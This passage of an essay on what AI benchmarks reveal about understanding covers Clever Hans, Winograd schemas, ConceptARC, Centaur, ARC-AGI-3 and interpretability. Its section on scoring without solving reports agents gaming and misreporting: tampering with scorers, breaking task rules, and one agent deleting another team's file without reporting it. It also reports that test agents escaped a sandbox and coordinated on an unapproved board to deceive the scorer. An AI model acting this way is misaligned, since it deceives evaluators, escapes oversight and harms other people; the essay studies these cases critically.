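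This would also explain why Mary's case is so convincing. Sassoli de Bianchi and Sassoli de Bianchi say that she already had a full structural understanding of colour in her room, and that she later gains a new way of accessing it. Bourget says that she grasps for the first time that some things are red. Both descriptions fit what happens to her. But Mary wants to know what an experience is like, so it is no surprise that she needs to have it. Her case gives little reason to think that understanding algebra or engineering also requires experience. Annie's case may be similar to Mary's, since part of what she comes to grasp is the animals' suffering. Bourget's general theory depends on the cases of Tara and Sue, which wider accounts of ability can explain about as well as he can.

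### The hieroglyph copyist

Even if understanding requires conscious experience, experience might not be sufficient for it. Krzanowski (2025), in *Consciousness, normativity, and intrinsic meaning in large language models*, imagines someone copying Egyptian hieroglyphs. The copyist is conscious, pays attention and intends to draw each sign. An Egyptologist could read the result, but the copyist understands none of it. Krzanowski concludes that even if language models were conscious and had goals, they might not understand their own words.

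The copyist example shows that making a chatbot conscious would not automatically give it understanding. It is consistent with Bourget's view that understanding requires an experience of the content, because the copyist experiences the shapes of the signs but not the harvests or kings they describe.

Krzanowski thinks the copyist lacks commitment to the truth of what the signs say. Someone who understands a statement can be right or wrong about it by her own standards, and can recognise a mistake and respond to reasons. He argues that language models also lack this commitment, because they are only trained to make likely text more probable. This claim is much more doubtful. The argument for it commits what Millière and Buckner call the redescription fallacy, and models do sometimes find and correct their own errors. Krzanowski adds that a model trained on grammatical nonsense would produce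 fluent nonsense. But so would a child who had heard only nonsense, and we do not infer from this that ordinary children fail to understand what they say.

### A test of understanding as a test of consciousness

These disagreements affect what a benchmark can establish. Let E stand for "the system has the experience that understanding requires". If nothing can understand without that experience, then a system cannot be more likely to understand than to have it:

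P(U | S) ≤ P(E | S)

Suppose an examiner thinks there is a 1 in 20 chance that a model has the required experience, and that a high score does not raise this chance. Then even after a perfect score, the probability that the model understands is 5 per cent or less. Asking harder questions, or more of them, will not help. In the likelihood formula, P(S | not-U) may be high however good the examination is, because the systems without understanding now include any that perform like Chatbot Z.

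To overcome this limit, the examiner would also have to test for consciousness. If Bourget is right, showing that the model has experiences would not be enough, because the copyist has them too. The examiner would need to know whether the model's experiences, or its dispositions to have them, concern the subject of the examination.

With animals, researchers look for behaviour that experience would explain. An injured animal may tend its wound or give up something it values to avoid being hurt again. The philosopher Jonathan Birch argues in *The Edge of Sentience* (2024) that this method fails for language models because of what he calls the gaming problem. Grzankowski and colleagues discounted a model's reports of experience because its training text is full of such reports. That text also describes how people behave in pain and includes the scientific papers that explain which signs researchers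 look for. A model is therefore likely to produce those signs too, whether or not it feels anything.

A system can "game" a test in this sense without intending to deceive. A student who has seen the marking scheme may write answers to match it without meaning to cheat, but the examiner still learns less from them. Say a model would describe its feelings movingly in 99 per cent of conversations if it had feelings, and in 98 per cent if it did not. The description then multiplies the odds that it has feelings by only 99/98, or about 1.01. Denials are no more informative, since a developer can just as easily train a model to deny having experiences. Shanahan raises a similar worry in *Simulacra as conscious exotica*, where he asks whether it can make sense to call such agents conscious, given that they are simulacra of human behaviour and that what they do can look like mere role play.

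Gaming is a much bigger problem for tests of experience than for tests of ability. A computer can check whether a mathematical proof is valid, even if the model that wrote it learned to write proofs by imitation. No similar check exists for experience, because nobody can compare a model's description of pain with the pain itself, however original the description is.

In 2017, Susan Schneider and Edwin Turner proposed getting around this by keeping a system from learning about consciousness and then seeing whether it arrives at the idea by itself. It would be striking if a model that had never come across talk of inner experience began to puzzle over it. But such talk is common in novels, letters and everyday conversation, so removing it would discard much of the text that makes a language model capable. A failure would also prove little, since a dog may have experiences without ever puzzling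 over them. Birch recommends looking beyond behaviour for what he calls deep computational markers, which are features of a system's processing that a theory of consciousness links with experience. Researchers disagree about which theory to use, and so about which markers would count.

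## What tests of AI systems can and cannot rule out

Nobody has a test that reliably detects experience, so a benchmark score cannot show whether a model understands in a sense that requires experience. Functional understanding is easier to test for. A model that works problems out and one that relies on a shortcut may give the same answers to every question in a benchmark, but their answers will differ on some other question, and an examiner can look for it. Psychologists used this method more than a century ago to test Clever Hans, a horse that appeared to do arithmetic.

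### Clever Hans

Wilhelm von Osten, a retired schoolteacher in Berlin, spent years teaching arithmetic to a horse called Hans. By 1904 Hans could apparently add, handle fractions and work out dates, tapping each answer with a hoof. A commission that included a circus manager and the psychologist Carl Stumpf watched Hans and found no trickery. Hans also answered strangers when von Osten was away, which seemed to rule out secret signals.

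Stumpf's student Oskar Pfungst then changed the procedure so that nobody present knew the answer. In one test, von Osten whispered a number in the horse's ear, Pfungst whispered another, and Hans had to add them. He almost always failed, and he also failed when he could not see the person asking. Pfungst found that people leaned forward very slightly to watch the hoof after asking a question, and straightened up when the taps reached the right number. Hans began tapping when they leaned forward and stopped when they straightened up. The questioners, including von Osten, did not know they were moving.

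Asking Hans more questions of the usual kind would not have shown that he was watching people's heads instead of adding. As long as the questioner knew the answer, a horse doing either would tap the same number of times.

AI researchers call it a "Clever Hans" effect when a model gets right answers from a cue the test's designers overlooked. In 2019 Sebastian Lapuschkin and colleagues described an image classifier that was good at recognising horses. Many of the horse pictures in its data had a photographer's tag in the corner, and when the researchers pasted the tag onto a picture of a sports car, the classifier labelled the car a horse.

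### Winograd schemas

In 2011 the computer scientist Hector Levesque proposed a test for machines that he hoped would contain no such cues. The machine has to work out what an ambiguous pronoun refers to in sentences called Winograd schemas, where changing one word changes the answer. For example, in "The trophy doesn't fit in the suitcase because it's too big", "it" refers to the trophy. If "big" is replaced with "small", "it" refers to the suitcase. The grammar is the same either way, so choosing correctly seems to require knowing something about containers. Guessing gets about half of the answers right.

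The winner of the 2016 Winograd Schema Challenge got 58 per cent, little better than guessing, whereas people get about 90. Four years later, GPT-3 scored nearly 90 per cent on a standard set of 273 schemas. OpenAI found that almost half of them overlapped with the model's training text, but GPT-3 did only slightly worse on the rest, so memorisation explains little of its success.

Few sceptics changed their minds. Levesque had expected the test to work because he thought nobody could pass it without knowing how things like trophies and suitcases behave, but by 2020 there were reasons to doubt this. Some schemas contain associations that give the answer away. In "The lions ate the zebras because they are predators", the words "lions" and "predators" occur together so often that a system hardly needs the rest of the sentence to answer correctly. In 2018 Paul Trichelair and colleagues had swapped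 the names in schemas where this should also swap the answer, and the systems of the time often gave the same answer as before. GPT-3 also made mistakes on other questions that a child would get right.

After seeing the score, the sceptics in effect raised their estimate of P(S | not-U), the chance that a system without understanding would score that well. This is legitimate if they can name the shortcut the system used and show where it fails, as Trichelair and colleagues did for earlier systems. Otherwise anyone could dismiss any result by deciding that the test was easier than it looked, and no test could count in a machine's favour.

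### How much a score is worth

Examiners can avoid some of this hindsight by estimating the value of a test before they run it. The likelihood formula is easiest to use with two definite hypotheses about how a model gets its answers:

posterior odds = prior odds × likelihood ratio

The prior odds are the odds before the test, and the posterior odds are the odds after it. The likelihood ratio is the probability of the result if one hypothesis is true, divided by its probability if the other is true.

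Here is an example with invented numbers. An examiner wants to know whether a model solves some kind of problem with a sound method or a shortcut. She thinks the probability of a high score on a published benchmark is 0.9 if the model has a sound method and 0.6 if it uses a shortcut. She also writes variants of the questions on which the shortcut should fail.

| Result | Probability given a sound method | Probability given a shortcut | Odds of a sound method multiplied by |
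|---|---|---|---|
| High score on the benchmark | 0.9 | 0.6 | 1.5 |
| High score on the variants | 0.8 | 0.05 | 16 |
| Low score on the variants | 0.2 | 0.95 | about 0.21 |

If she starts at even odds, a high score on the benchmark raises them to 1.5 to 1, or 60 per cent. A high score on the variants alone would raise them to 16 to 1, or 94 per cent. A model with a sound method is less likely to do well on the variants than on the benchmark, but they are better evidence because a model using the shortcut so rarely does well on them.

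More questions of the same kind may add almost no evidence that a system understands. Ten benchmarks that each multiplied the odds of understanding by 1.5 would together multiply them by 1.5^10, or about 58, but only if each benchmark gave a shortcut a new chance to fail. If all ten contain the same cue, a model that uses it to pass one will probably pass the other nine too, as the horse Clever Hans did with one questioner after another.

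When two hypotheses predict exactly the same behaviour, the likelihood ratio is 1 for every possible result, so no result changes the odds between them. Until Pfungst changed the procedure, the horse Clever Hans would have given the same answers whether he was doing arithmetic or watching his questioner's head. The hypotheses that Chatbot Z understands with conscious experience and that it understands without it always predict the same behaviour, so no score can favour one over the other.

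The calculation also compares only the hypotheses that someone has thought of. A model without a sound method might still pass the variants by using a different shortcut, as small versions of GPT-3 did when they copied the most common number in puzzles with new wording. The examiner's estimate of 0.05 applies only to the shortcut she had in mind.

### Defining a concept and using it

One way to look for such failures is to check whether a model can apply a concept it can define. In *Potemkin Understanding in Large Language Models*, Marina Mancoridis and colleagues did this for 32 concepts from literature, game theory and the psychology of bias.

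Their argument about exams relies on the fact that people's misunderstandings follow patterns. Someone who wrongly thinks that the lines of a haiku have five, eight and five syllables will get every haiku wrong in the same way, so one or two questions will reveal the mistake. To put this formally, they treat an interpretation of a concept as a function f that gives each relevant text the value 1 if it fits the concept and 0 if it doesn't. The correct interpretation is f\*, and F_h is the set of interpretations that people might have. A *keystone* is a smallest set of questions S such that

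if f is in F_h and f(x) = f\*(x) for every x in S, then f = f\*.

A person who answers the keystone correctly must therefore interpret the concept correctly. The same inference works for language models if they misunderstand concepts only in ways that people do. Mancoridis and colleagues use the term "potemkin understanding" for cases where a model answers the keystone correctly but still misinterprets the concept, after the sham villages that Grigory Potemkin supposedly built to impress Catherine the Great.

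"Potemkin Understanding in Large Language Models" tested whether seven models, including GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and DeepSeek-R1, could use concepts they had defined correctly. The models had to recognise examples of a concept, produce an example that met certain constraints, and edit a text so that it did or didn't fit the concept. Economics students wrote the game theory examples. For the psychological biases, behavioural scientists labelled posts from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they are overreacting.

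The models gave correct definitions 94.2 per cent of the time. After a correct definition, they failed 40 per cent of the production tasks and 40 per cent of the editing tasks. When asked to recognise examples, they were wrong a little over a quarter of the time. The reported failure rate for this task is 0.55 because the error rate is doubled, so that a model that guessed would get 1. In one case GPT-4o correctly explained that alternate lines rhyme in an ABAB scheme, filled a gap in a poem with a word that didn't rhyme, and then agreed that it didn't.

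These results are strong evidence that a correct definition from one of those models was a poor indicator that it could use the concept, but weaker evidence that models misunderstand in ways that no person does. The argument depends on the doubtful assumption that anyone who can define a concept can use it. Bourget's philosophy student Sue could define supervenience for years before she could apply it, and many students have probably had the same experience. The formal framework also does not allow for slips. A poet who understands sonnets can still write a line with one syllable too many, so one such line does not show that she has the wrong f.

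All seven models date from 2024 or the first weeks of 2025, so their failure rates can't be used to judge current models. The gap has probably narrowed, at least in game theory. All five agents that Chandra and colleagues tested in 2026 found the best strategies for the three-hole game, which takes more than reciting definitions. The method remains useful because examiners can use it to check, with little effort, whether a correct definition from a new model is stronger evidence of understanding than one from an old model.

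### The right answer by the wrong rule

A model can also succeed on a test by using a different concept from the one the examiner meant. The clearest evidence comes from the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus (ARC), a collection of puzzles that François Chollet published in 2019 to measure how well people and machines handle unfamiliar problems. Each puzzle shows a few pairs of coloured grids, and the same rule turns the first grid of each pair into the second. The solver has to infer the rule and apply it to a new grid.

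ConceptARC is an easier set of 480 such puzzles, organised around 16 simple concepts such as "inside and outside" and "same and different". *Comparing Humans, GPT-4, and GPT-4V On Abstraction and Reasoning Tasks* (2023) reports that in the first study to use ConceptARC, people scored 91 per cent, a program that had won an ARC competition scored 52 per cent, and GPT-4 scored 25 per cent.

By 2025 the best models had caught up. In *Distinguishing Performance From Competence in Evaluations of Humanlike Abstract Reasoning* (2025), Beger, Yi and colleagues gave the puzzles to OpenAI's o3, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro and Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4, and asked each model to state the rule as well as produce the grid. They then sorted the rules by hand into three groups. An *intended* rule uses the concept the puzzle's designers had in mind, an *unintended* rule fits all the examples but misses that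 concept, and an *incorrect* rule doesn't fit the examples.

The models received the puzzle grids as tables of numbers, with an arbitrary number for each colour. In one puzzle, the correct rule was to remove the top and bottom objects, and a human participant and Claude both gave this rule. Gemini proposed sorting the shapes by size, breaking ties by colour number, and removing the first two. Its rule fitted the examples but gave the wrong answer for the new grid. In another puzzle, the answer was the colour in the middle of a row. Claude's rule was to find the values that occurred least often and return the second smallest, which happened to produce the right answer.

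The table gives the results for models that could also write and run Python programs. The last column covers the models' correct answers to the text version and people's correct answers to the picture version, since people saw only pictures.

| | Right grids from text | Right grids from pictures | Intended rule stated, from pictures | Right answers with an unintended or incorrect rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
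| o3 | 75.6% | 29.2% | 40.0% | about 27% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 60.4% | 5.8% | 23.5% | about 27% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 55.0% | 6.9% | 14.4% | about 19% |
| People | not tested | 73.0% | not comparable | about 7% |

More than a quarter of o3's right answers came with a rule that did not capture the idea the puzzle was testing. The score for people is lower than in 2023 because it counts only their first attempt.

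A model's stated rule might not be the one it used. Beger and colleagues checked this by comparing stated rules with grids, which agreed in over 90 per cent of the cases they examined. Classifying the rules also took some judgement. When four people independently classified a sample, pairs agreed about 85 per cent of the time on average.

The contrast with people is less certain than it looks in the last column. For about 19 per cent of people's correct answers, the rule was missing or too unclear to classify. If all of those answers relied on unintended rules, the human figure would be about 26 per cent, almost the same as o3's. That is unlikely, but the true difference could be much smaller than 20 points. People also did not see colours encoded as numbers, so the numbers could not mislead them. Beger and colleagues acknowledge that people might use similar shortcuts if they saw the text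 version, but reply that other researchers had taken high scores on that version as evidence of humanlike abstraction, and that this inference fails whatever people would do.

A few examples always fit more than one rule, so no solver can be sure which is right. Extra test grids help because rules that give the same answer on one grid may give different answers on another. For *ConceptARC at Scale*, Mondorf, Deliège and colleagues (2026) wrote a program that generates new puzzles of this kind and used it to make 100 for each of the 16 concepts, with ten test grids per puzzle. The new puzzles also address the concern that recent models had seen the originals, which have been public since 2023.

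The best model tested, Qwen3.5-27B, got 63 per cent of the individual grids right. It did well on puzzles about the centre of a grid (83 per cent) and badly on counting (33 per cent). But every model got all ten grids right on fewer than 24 per cent of the puzzles. If Qwen3.5-27B got every grid right when it knew a puzzle's rule and every grid wrong when it didn't, it would complete 63 per cent of the puzzles. If each answer independently had a 63 per cent chance of being right, it would complete about 1 per cent (0.63^10). The actual figure falls in between. On many puzzles, the model must have had a rule that worked for only some grids, or had the right rule but applied it unreliably.

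Some newer models still fail on ConceptARC-style puzzles. Mondorf and colleagues tested only models that anyone can download, so that others could repeat the work, and the ones they chose are far smaller than the strongest commercial systems. Their results don't show how those systems would do on the same puzzles or whether they would state the intended rules.

### Predicting people without reading the instructions

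A more extreme case is Centaur, a model that psychologists built to predict people's behaviour. Binz, Akata and colleagues (2024), in *Centaur*, presented it as a foundation model of human cognition. They took an existing language model, Llama 3.1 70B, and trained it further on written records of psychology experiments. The records covered more than 10 million individual trials by some 60,000 people in about 160 tasks, according to Pirolli (2025) in *Not Even Wrong*. Centaur predicted people's choices better than all the specialised models psychologists had developed for particular tasks.

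If Centaur predicts what people do because it represents what they are thinking about, its predictions should depend on the instructions they were given. Wei Liu and Nai Ding tested this in a 2026 critique by removing the instructions from the records or replacing them with an order to give the same letter every time. Anyone who understood that order would predict that letter each time, but Centaur often still predicted the choices participants had made under the original instructions.

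Centaur could predict choices without the true instructions because the records include what each person chose earlier, and people tend to repeat their choices. Someone who has pressed the left button after every loss will probably do so again, and a model can learn this without knowing what the buttons are for. The instructions made some difference, since Centaur generally predicted best when it had the true ones. But Liu and Ding's result shows that much of its accuracy didn't depend on them, so the accuracy is poor evidence that it understood the tasks.

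Other critics object to treating successful prediction as explanation. Pirolli describes Centaur as a move towards "a unified model of behavior sans cognition". *Taming the Centaur(s) with LAPITHS* (2026) raises the possibility that Centaur's results reflect peculiarities of the dataset instead of how people think. Binz and colleagues originally called Centaur the first true unified model of human cognition, but Pirolli notes that they tempered this claim in the final paper, published in 2025.

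The finding does not carry over to language models in general. Centaur's developers trained it to continue records of experiments, while chatbot developers train their models to follow instructions, and a current chatbot would have no trouble giving the same letter every time. More generally, testing a system on new cases cannot rule out a shortcut if those cases still contain the cue that makes it work. Binz and colleagues had checked Centaur on people and tasks that were not in its training data, which is more than many benchmarks do, but the new cases still contained the cue.

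### Scoring without solving

A model that uses a shortcut still produces an answer to the question, but models can also score well because they had access to the answer or interfered with the scoring.

The older problem is contamination, in which a benchmark's answers leak into a model's training data. Agents with tools can also find answers during the test. NIST, the US government's standards agency, uses the term "solution contamination" for cases where an agent solves a task using information that the test's designers did not intend it to have and that it would not have in the realistic setting they were imitating. For example, an agent asked to fix a bug in a well-known program might look up the fix that the programmers later published.

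Other agents break the rules. UK AISI, the British government's AI Security Institute, counts it as cheating when a model goes outside the permitted scope of a task or does something the rules explicitly forbid. The institute uses another language model to search the records of each run for cheating. That model can miss cases, so the institute treats its figures as lower bounds.

The security company Gray Swan launched its *Frontier Hazard Tracker* in December 2026 to measure how often agents cheat on ordinary tasks. Its researchers ran 20 models through 25 scenarios. Faisal (2026) explains in *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* that the scenarios span 11 environments, that each variant was run five times, and that cheating includes tampering with the scorer and reaching a goal in a way that defeats its purpose. In one run, an agent that had to free up space on a shared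 system deleted a large file that another team was still using and did not report it.

Cheating rates differed widely between models. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cheated in 0.8 per cent of runs, Google's Gemini 4 Neon in 8.0 per cent and its Gemini 3.8 Flash in 62.8 per cent. The figures are imprecise because there were so few scenarios. Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5, for example, cheated in 4.1 per cent of runs, but Faisal puts its true rate between 1.2 and 7.8 per cent. Gray Swan keeps its scenarios private so that they stay out of training data. It also sells private evaluations to AI developers, though it pays for the public ones itself.

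These rates come from tasks where an agent can gain by cheating, so one can't simply subtract them from a score on another benchmark. They do show that agents with the same score may have solved very different numbers of tasks. Suppose one agent solves 70 of 100 tasks, while another solves 40 and cheats successfully on 30 of the other 60. Both will score 70 unless somebody reads the records.

Cheating on a benchmark can take considerable skill. In July 2026, according to Faisal, OpenAI agents taking a cybersecurity benchmark escaped from their isolated test environment. About 1,200 of them exchanged more than 70,000 messages on an unapproved bulletin board, where they looked for ways to deceive the automatic scorer. An agent that succeeds may well have a good functional understanding of the scorer, but its score is supposed to be evidence of its cybersecurity ability.

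The mathematical results of 2026 are better evidence, partly because computer-checked proofs of new theorems leave little room for any of this.

### Games without instructions

Testers can also keep answers out of reach by giving models unpublished problems. The newest version of Chollet's test, ARC-AGI-3, consists of simple turn-based games on a grid. The player gets no instructions and has to find out by experiment what each action does, what counts as winning, and how to win. People can solve all of the games. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* (September 2026) lists four abilities that the games test: exploring, building a model of the environment, setting goals, and planning.

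A system cannot rely on stored answers here, because the scored games are not public, or on pressing buttons at random, because that wastes moves. GPT-6 Astra needed fewer actions than the median human tester on 96 per cent of the levels. ARC Prize observed that it turned unfamiliar games into compact sets of logical rules and invented its own shorthand to track the state of play and plan its moves. One would expect this behaviour from a system that works out how a game functions. It is hard to think of a shortcut that would do as well on games with different rules.

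The scores depend heavily on the software around the model. GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7 per cent with ARC Prize's standard set-up, which carries forward only the notes that the model writes. It scored 99.9 per cent with an alternative set-up that also preserves the model's internal reasoning from one move to the next and condenses long histories.

Newer models have raised both figures, as Faisal (2026), in *ARC Prize 2026*, reports:

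| Model | Standard set-up | Set-up that preserves reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra (September 2026) | 62.7% | 99.9% |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 70.3% | 100% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 81.2% | not reported |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 49.8% | 97.5% |

Much smaller systems score nearly as well. *No Silver Bullets for Top-Ranked ARC-AGI-2 & 3 Agents* (Frieder, 2026) describes an entry to this year's competition that scored 75.56 on the public leaderboard using a compressed open model on a single graphics card, without internet access. The agents tried short series of actions to test hypotheses about a game, and recorded in files which rules they had confirmed and which they had ruled out. Frieder attributes the result to many design choices working together rather than to any one component. In Chen and colleagues' terms, an embedded system passed the test, and it would be a mistake to credit the language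 model alone with everything the system worked out.

The test is also narrow. A perfect score is strong evidence that a system can learn how small, unfamiliar worlds work when every rule is simple and the feedback is reliable. It is weaker evidence about law or medicine, where the rules are not all simple and the feedback is unreliable. ARC Prize itself doesn't consider the question settled, and Faisal reports that it is preparing a fourth version, with tasks that require new ideas instead of new combinations of known ones.

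### When failure is not incompetence

The gap between 62.7 and 99.9 per cent is also a reason for caution about low scores. OpenAI had noticed something similar in July 2026. Its model GPT-5.6 Sol had solved a longstanding problem in mathematics but, to the company's puzzlement, did badly on ARC-AGI-3. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) attributes much of the low score to the standard set-up, in which the model lost its earlier reasoning. When the company changed two settings so that the model kept its reasoning and condensed long histories, the score tripled. In one game where no leading model had got past the first level, Sol completed all six. OpenAI had an interest in a better score, but the model's weights had not changed, so the old score must have understated what the model could do.

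Cognitive scientists distinguish between *competence*, the underlying ability, and *performance*, what someone does on a particular occasion. In *Anthropocentric bias in language model evaluation* (2024), Raphaël Millière and Charles Rathkopf point out that a student can perform well without competence by cheating, or perform badly despite competence because of panic. Researchers readily consider explanations like panic when people perform badly, and Millière and Rathkopf argue that refusing to consider such explanations for models, without a good reason, suggests an anthropocentric bias. They suspect that this bias comes from a reasonable wish to avoid the opposite error, crediting models with human abilities too easily, but they don't think it corrects that error.

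A model can work out the rule of a ConceptARC puzzle, for example, and still get the answer wrong. When the puzzles were shown as pictures, Gemini 2.5 Pro got only 5.8 per cent of the grids right but stated the intended rule for 23.5 per cent of the puzzles. One reason is that the models often misjudged the size of a grid in a picture, which is enough to make an answer wrong.

A test's format can hide an ability. Psychologists use false-belief tests to check whether a child realises that someone else can be mistaken, for instance about where a toy is after someone has moved it. A language model that has only learned to continue text may not answer the question in the required form. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) notes that such a model can still show the ability in the probabilities it gives to different continuations. If it consistently gives "she looks in the basket" a higher probability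 than "she looks in the box" in stories where the basket is the right answer, its failure to reply properly is weak evidence about whether it tracks beliefs.

Comparisons between models and people can be unfair if only the people get instructions and practice. Researchers had reported that language models were worse than people at sentences with clauses nested inside one another. In 2022 Andrew Lampinen pointed out that the people had received instructions and practice, while the models had received neither. When he put a few examples in the prompt, a large model did better than the people had. The gap in the original comparison was due to practice at least as much as to any difference in grammatical ability.

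In the odds calculation, these are all reasons to think that P(failure | sound method) is higher than it looks. In the invented example, the examiner thought that a model with a sound method would fail her variants 20 per cent of the time, so a failure divided the odds by almost five. Suppose she learns that the format was so awkward that even a model with a sound method would fail 90 per cent of the time. The ratio for a failure is then 0.9/0.95, or about 0.95, so she learns almost nothing from a failure. A pass is also weaker evidence than before, because its ratio falls from 16 to 0.1/0.05, or 2.

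Such excuses are open to abuse, as the sceptics' were after GPT-3 passed the Winograd test. Anyone can defend a favourite model by saying that it could have answered if the question had been asked differently. The remedy is the same. Whoever offers the excuse should name the obstacle, remove it and run the test again, as OpenAI and Lampinen did. If the model still fails, the failure should count against it.

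Examiners may also hold models to a standard that people don't meet. The philosopher Cameron Buckner calls this "anthropofabulation", judging other minds against an inflated picture of human competence. *Language Models as Models of Language* (2024) applies the idea to grammar. Linguists often excuse people's grammatical errors as lapses of attention or memory, but might expect a neural network to be almost perfect before they credit it with the same competence. When people take the same test under matched conditions, their errors should count too. On ConceptARC, people got more than a quarter of the grids wrong on their first attempt, but we don't conclude from those errors that they lack the concept of "inside".

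Millière and Rathkopf warn against another bias, dismissing a method merely because people don't use it. Their warning is relevant to how we interpret the unintended rules in ConceptARC. Beger and colleagues did not mark rules down for sounding like a programmer's. When o3 described the middle colour as the element at position ⌊n/2⌋ in a list of odd length n, they accepted this as the intended rule, because it works for any such row. They also did not call the unintended rules incorrect, and they allow that unhumanlike reasoning may be what scientists want when they look for new patterns in data. But Gemini's rule about colour numbers would be faulty even if people used it, because swapping the numbers that stand for red and blue may change which shapes it removes from an otherwise identical picture.

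## What the inside of a model can add

When Qwen3.5-27B got only some of a puzzle's ten grids right, Mondorf and colleagues could not tell from its answers whether it was using the wrong rule or applying the right one unreliably. Researchers in mechanistic interpretability try to answer such questions by examining the computation that produced the answers. They can record every number a model computes, which nobody can do with a brain, but they still have to find out what the numbers stand for.

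### Features, circuits and interventions

As a model processes a token, each of its layers produces a list of numbers, one for each artificial neuron. Single neurons are seldom informative because a model has to represent far more things than it has neurons, so each neuron becomes active for many unrelated reasons. Researchers therefore look for *features*, which are patterns of activity that correspond to something recognisable, such as Texas or a number ending in 6. One way to find them is to train a second network to imitate part of the model with only a small fraction of its own units active at any moment. Researchers then label each unit according to the texts that activate it. A *circuit* is a group of features or other components that together carry out a task.

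*On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee et al., 2025) applied this method to Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small commercial model that Anthropic released in October 2024. The model completes "the capital of the state containing Dallas is" with "Austin". It might have memorised that Dallas goes with Austin, or it might first identify the state as Texas and then retrieve the capital of Texas. The paper's diagram showed both routes. Features for Dallas activated features for Texas, which combined with features for capital cities to favour "Austin", and Dallas also linked directly to Austin.

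Such a diagram is only a hypothesis, because it describes the second network, which imitates the model imperfectly. To test it, the researchers intervened in the model itself. When they suppressed the Dallas features, the Texas features weakened and the model named other state capitals. When they replaced the Texas features with California features, found with a similar sentence about Oakland, the model answered "Sacramento". A memorised link between Dallas and Austin alone would not explain why the answer changed in this way.

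Lindsey and colleagues' method gave them satisfying insight into only about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and they chose their published examples from these successes. According to Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025), a summary of the work for general readers, people needed a few hours to understand the circuits behind a prompt of only tens of words. The Dallas result therefore shows that a model can reason in two steps, but not that it usually does.

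### Why the route to an answer matters

In 2023 Bubeck and colleagues at Microsoft argued that GPT-4 showed "sparks" of general intelligence because it did well on many unusual tasks. In *Real sparks of artificial intelligence and the importance of inner interpretability*, Grzankowski (2024) objects that Bubeck and colleagues looked only at inputs and outputs, and a mimic could produce the same outputs from the same inputs. In his view, behaviour is intelligent only if the meaning of the system's internal states helps to explain it.

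In an example from the philosopher Fred Dretske, a soprano's high note shatters a glass. The word she sings may mean "love", but its meaning doesn't explain why the glass broke, because the note would have shattered it whatever the word meant. Dretske also described how meaning could make a difference. Suppose an animal has a brain state that reliably occurs when there is fruit overhead. Reaching up in that state brings food, so the animal learns to reach whenever the state occurs. Dretske holds that the state now represents fruit, because the animal uses it as a sign of fruit. Grzankowski suggests that training could do something similar for a language model, by strengthening internal states that are useful because of what they indicate.

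Grzankowski compares two small models. Given a sentence such as "John and Mary went to the shops, and John gave a bottle of milk to", GPT-2 Small continues with "Mary". In 2022, Wang and colleagues traced this answer to a circuit that finds the names in the sentence, discards any name that occurs twice and outputs the one that is left. A person might use the fact that people don't usually give things to themselves. The circuit needs no information about giving, so Grzankowski does not count its answer as a sign of linguistic competence.

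Li and colleagues trained the other model, Othello-GPT, on lists of moves from the board game Othello. It was never shown a board or given the rules, but it learned to continue with legal moves, even after an opening left out of its training data. This is hard to do from the list alone, because a single move can change the colour of many discs. The researchers could read the state of each square from the model's internal activity. When they altered that activity as if a disc had changed colour, the model chose moves that were legal on the altered board. If this finding is right, Grzankowski says, it is a real spark of intelligence, because the model uses its internal board for what it represents.

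Grzankowski's argument is easier to accept for GPT-2 Small than for Othello-GPT, because we can see that the name circuit falls short without a theory of meaning. In the text "John and Mary went to the shops. John was thirsty, so Mary gave a bottle of milk to", both names occur twice, so the circuit's rule leaves no name to choose. An examiner who knows about the circuit can try sentences like this one and confirm the weakness from the model's answers. The verdict on Othello-GPT depends more on Dretske's theory, which Grzankowski admits is controversial. But someone who rejects the theory can still learn from the experiment that the model does more than repeat which moves tend to follow which.

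### From memorised sums to a general method

Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, analysed a simpler system in more detail. They trained a one-layer network to do addition modulo 113, in which the count starts again from 0 at 113, much as hours do on a clock. For example, 55 + 71 = 126 counts as 13. The network received each number as an arbitrary symbol, with nothing to indicate that 56 comes after 55.

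The model was trained on 30 per cent of the 12,769 possible pairs of numbers. It soon got all of these right but did badly on the rest, as one would expect if it had memorised the answers. After around 10,000 passes through the training data, its score on the unseen pairs rose to nearly 100 per cent. Researchers call such late improvement *grokking*.

Nanda and colleagues found that the network had learned to treat numbers as angles. Adding two numbers then means adding their angles, which the network can do with sines and cosines because of two identities:

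cos(x + y) = cos x cos y − sin x sin y

sin(x + y) = sin x cos y + cos x sin y

A clock with 12 hours makes a convenient example. Each hour is 30°, so 9 is x = 270° and 5 is y = 150°. Then cos x = 0, sin x = −1, cos y ≈ −0.866 and sin y = 0.5, which gives

cos(x + y) = 0 × (−0.866) − (−1) × 0.5 = 0.5

sin(x + y) = (−1) × (−0.866) + 0 × 0.5 = 0.866

The angle with this cosine and sine is 60°, which is two o'clock on a clock face, the correct time five hours after nine. The method doesn't need to subtract 12, because a full turn leads back to the same point.

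The network then scores every possible answer by the cosine of the angle between it and the sum. The right answer scores 1, but with 113 numbers on the circle, its neighbours are only about 3.2° away and score 0.998. The network avoids near-ties by using five circles at once. On these circles, the step from one number to the next is 14, 35, 41, 42 or 52 times as large. If all five count equally, three of the candidates for 55 + 71 score as follows:

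| Size of step, in multiples of 3.2° | 13 (right) | 14 | 21 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 14 | 1 | 0.71 | 1.00 |
| 35 | 1 | −0.37 | −0.99 |
| 41 | 1 | −0.65 | 0.82 |
| 42 | 1 | −0.69 | 0.99 |
| 52 | 1 | −0.97 | −0.42 |
| Total | 5 | −1.97 | 1.40 |

On the circle with the smallest steps, eight steps make almost exactly one full turn, so 21 scores nearly as well as 13. The other circles lower 21's total.

Interventions supported this account. The network did no better than chance when the researchers removed the five frequencies that correspond to these circles, and slightly better than before when they removed all the others.

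They also measured the memorised answers and the general method separately during training. The network first memorised the answers, then gradually built up the general method while its score on unseen pairs was still low. The score jumped only later, as a penalty on large weights removed the memorised answers. For a time, the network contained a general method that its test results did not reveal.

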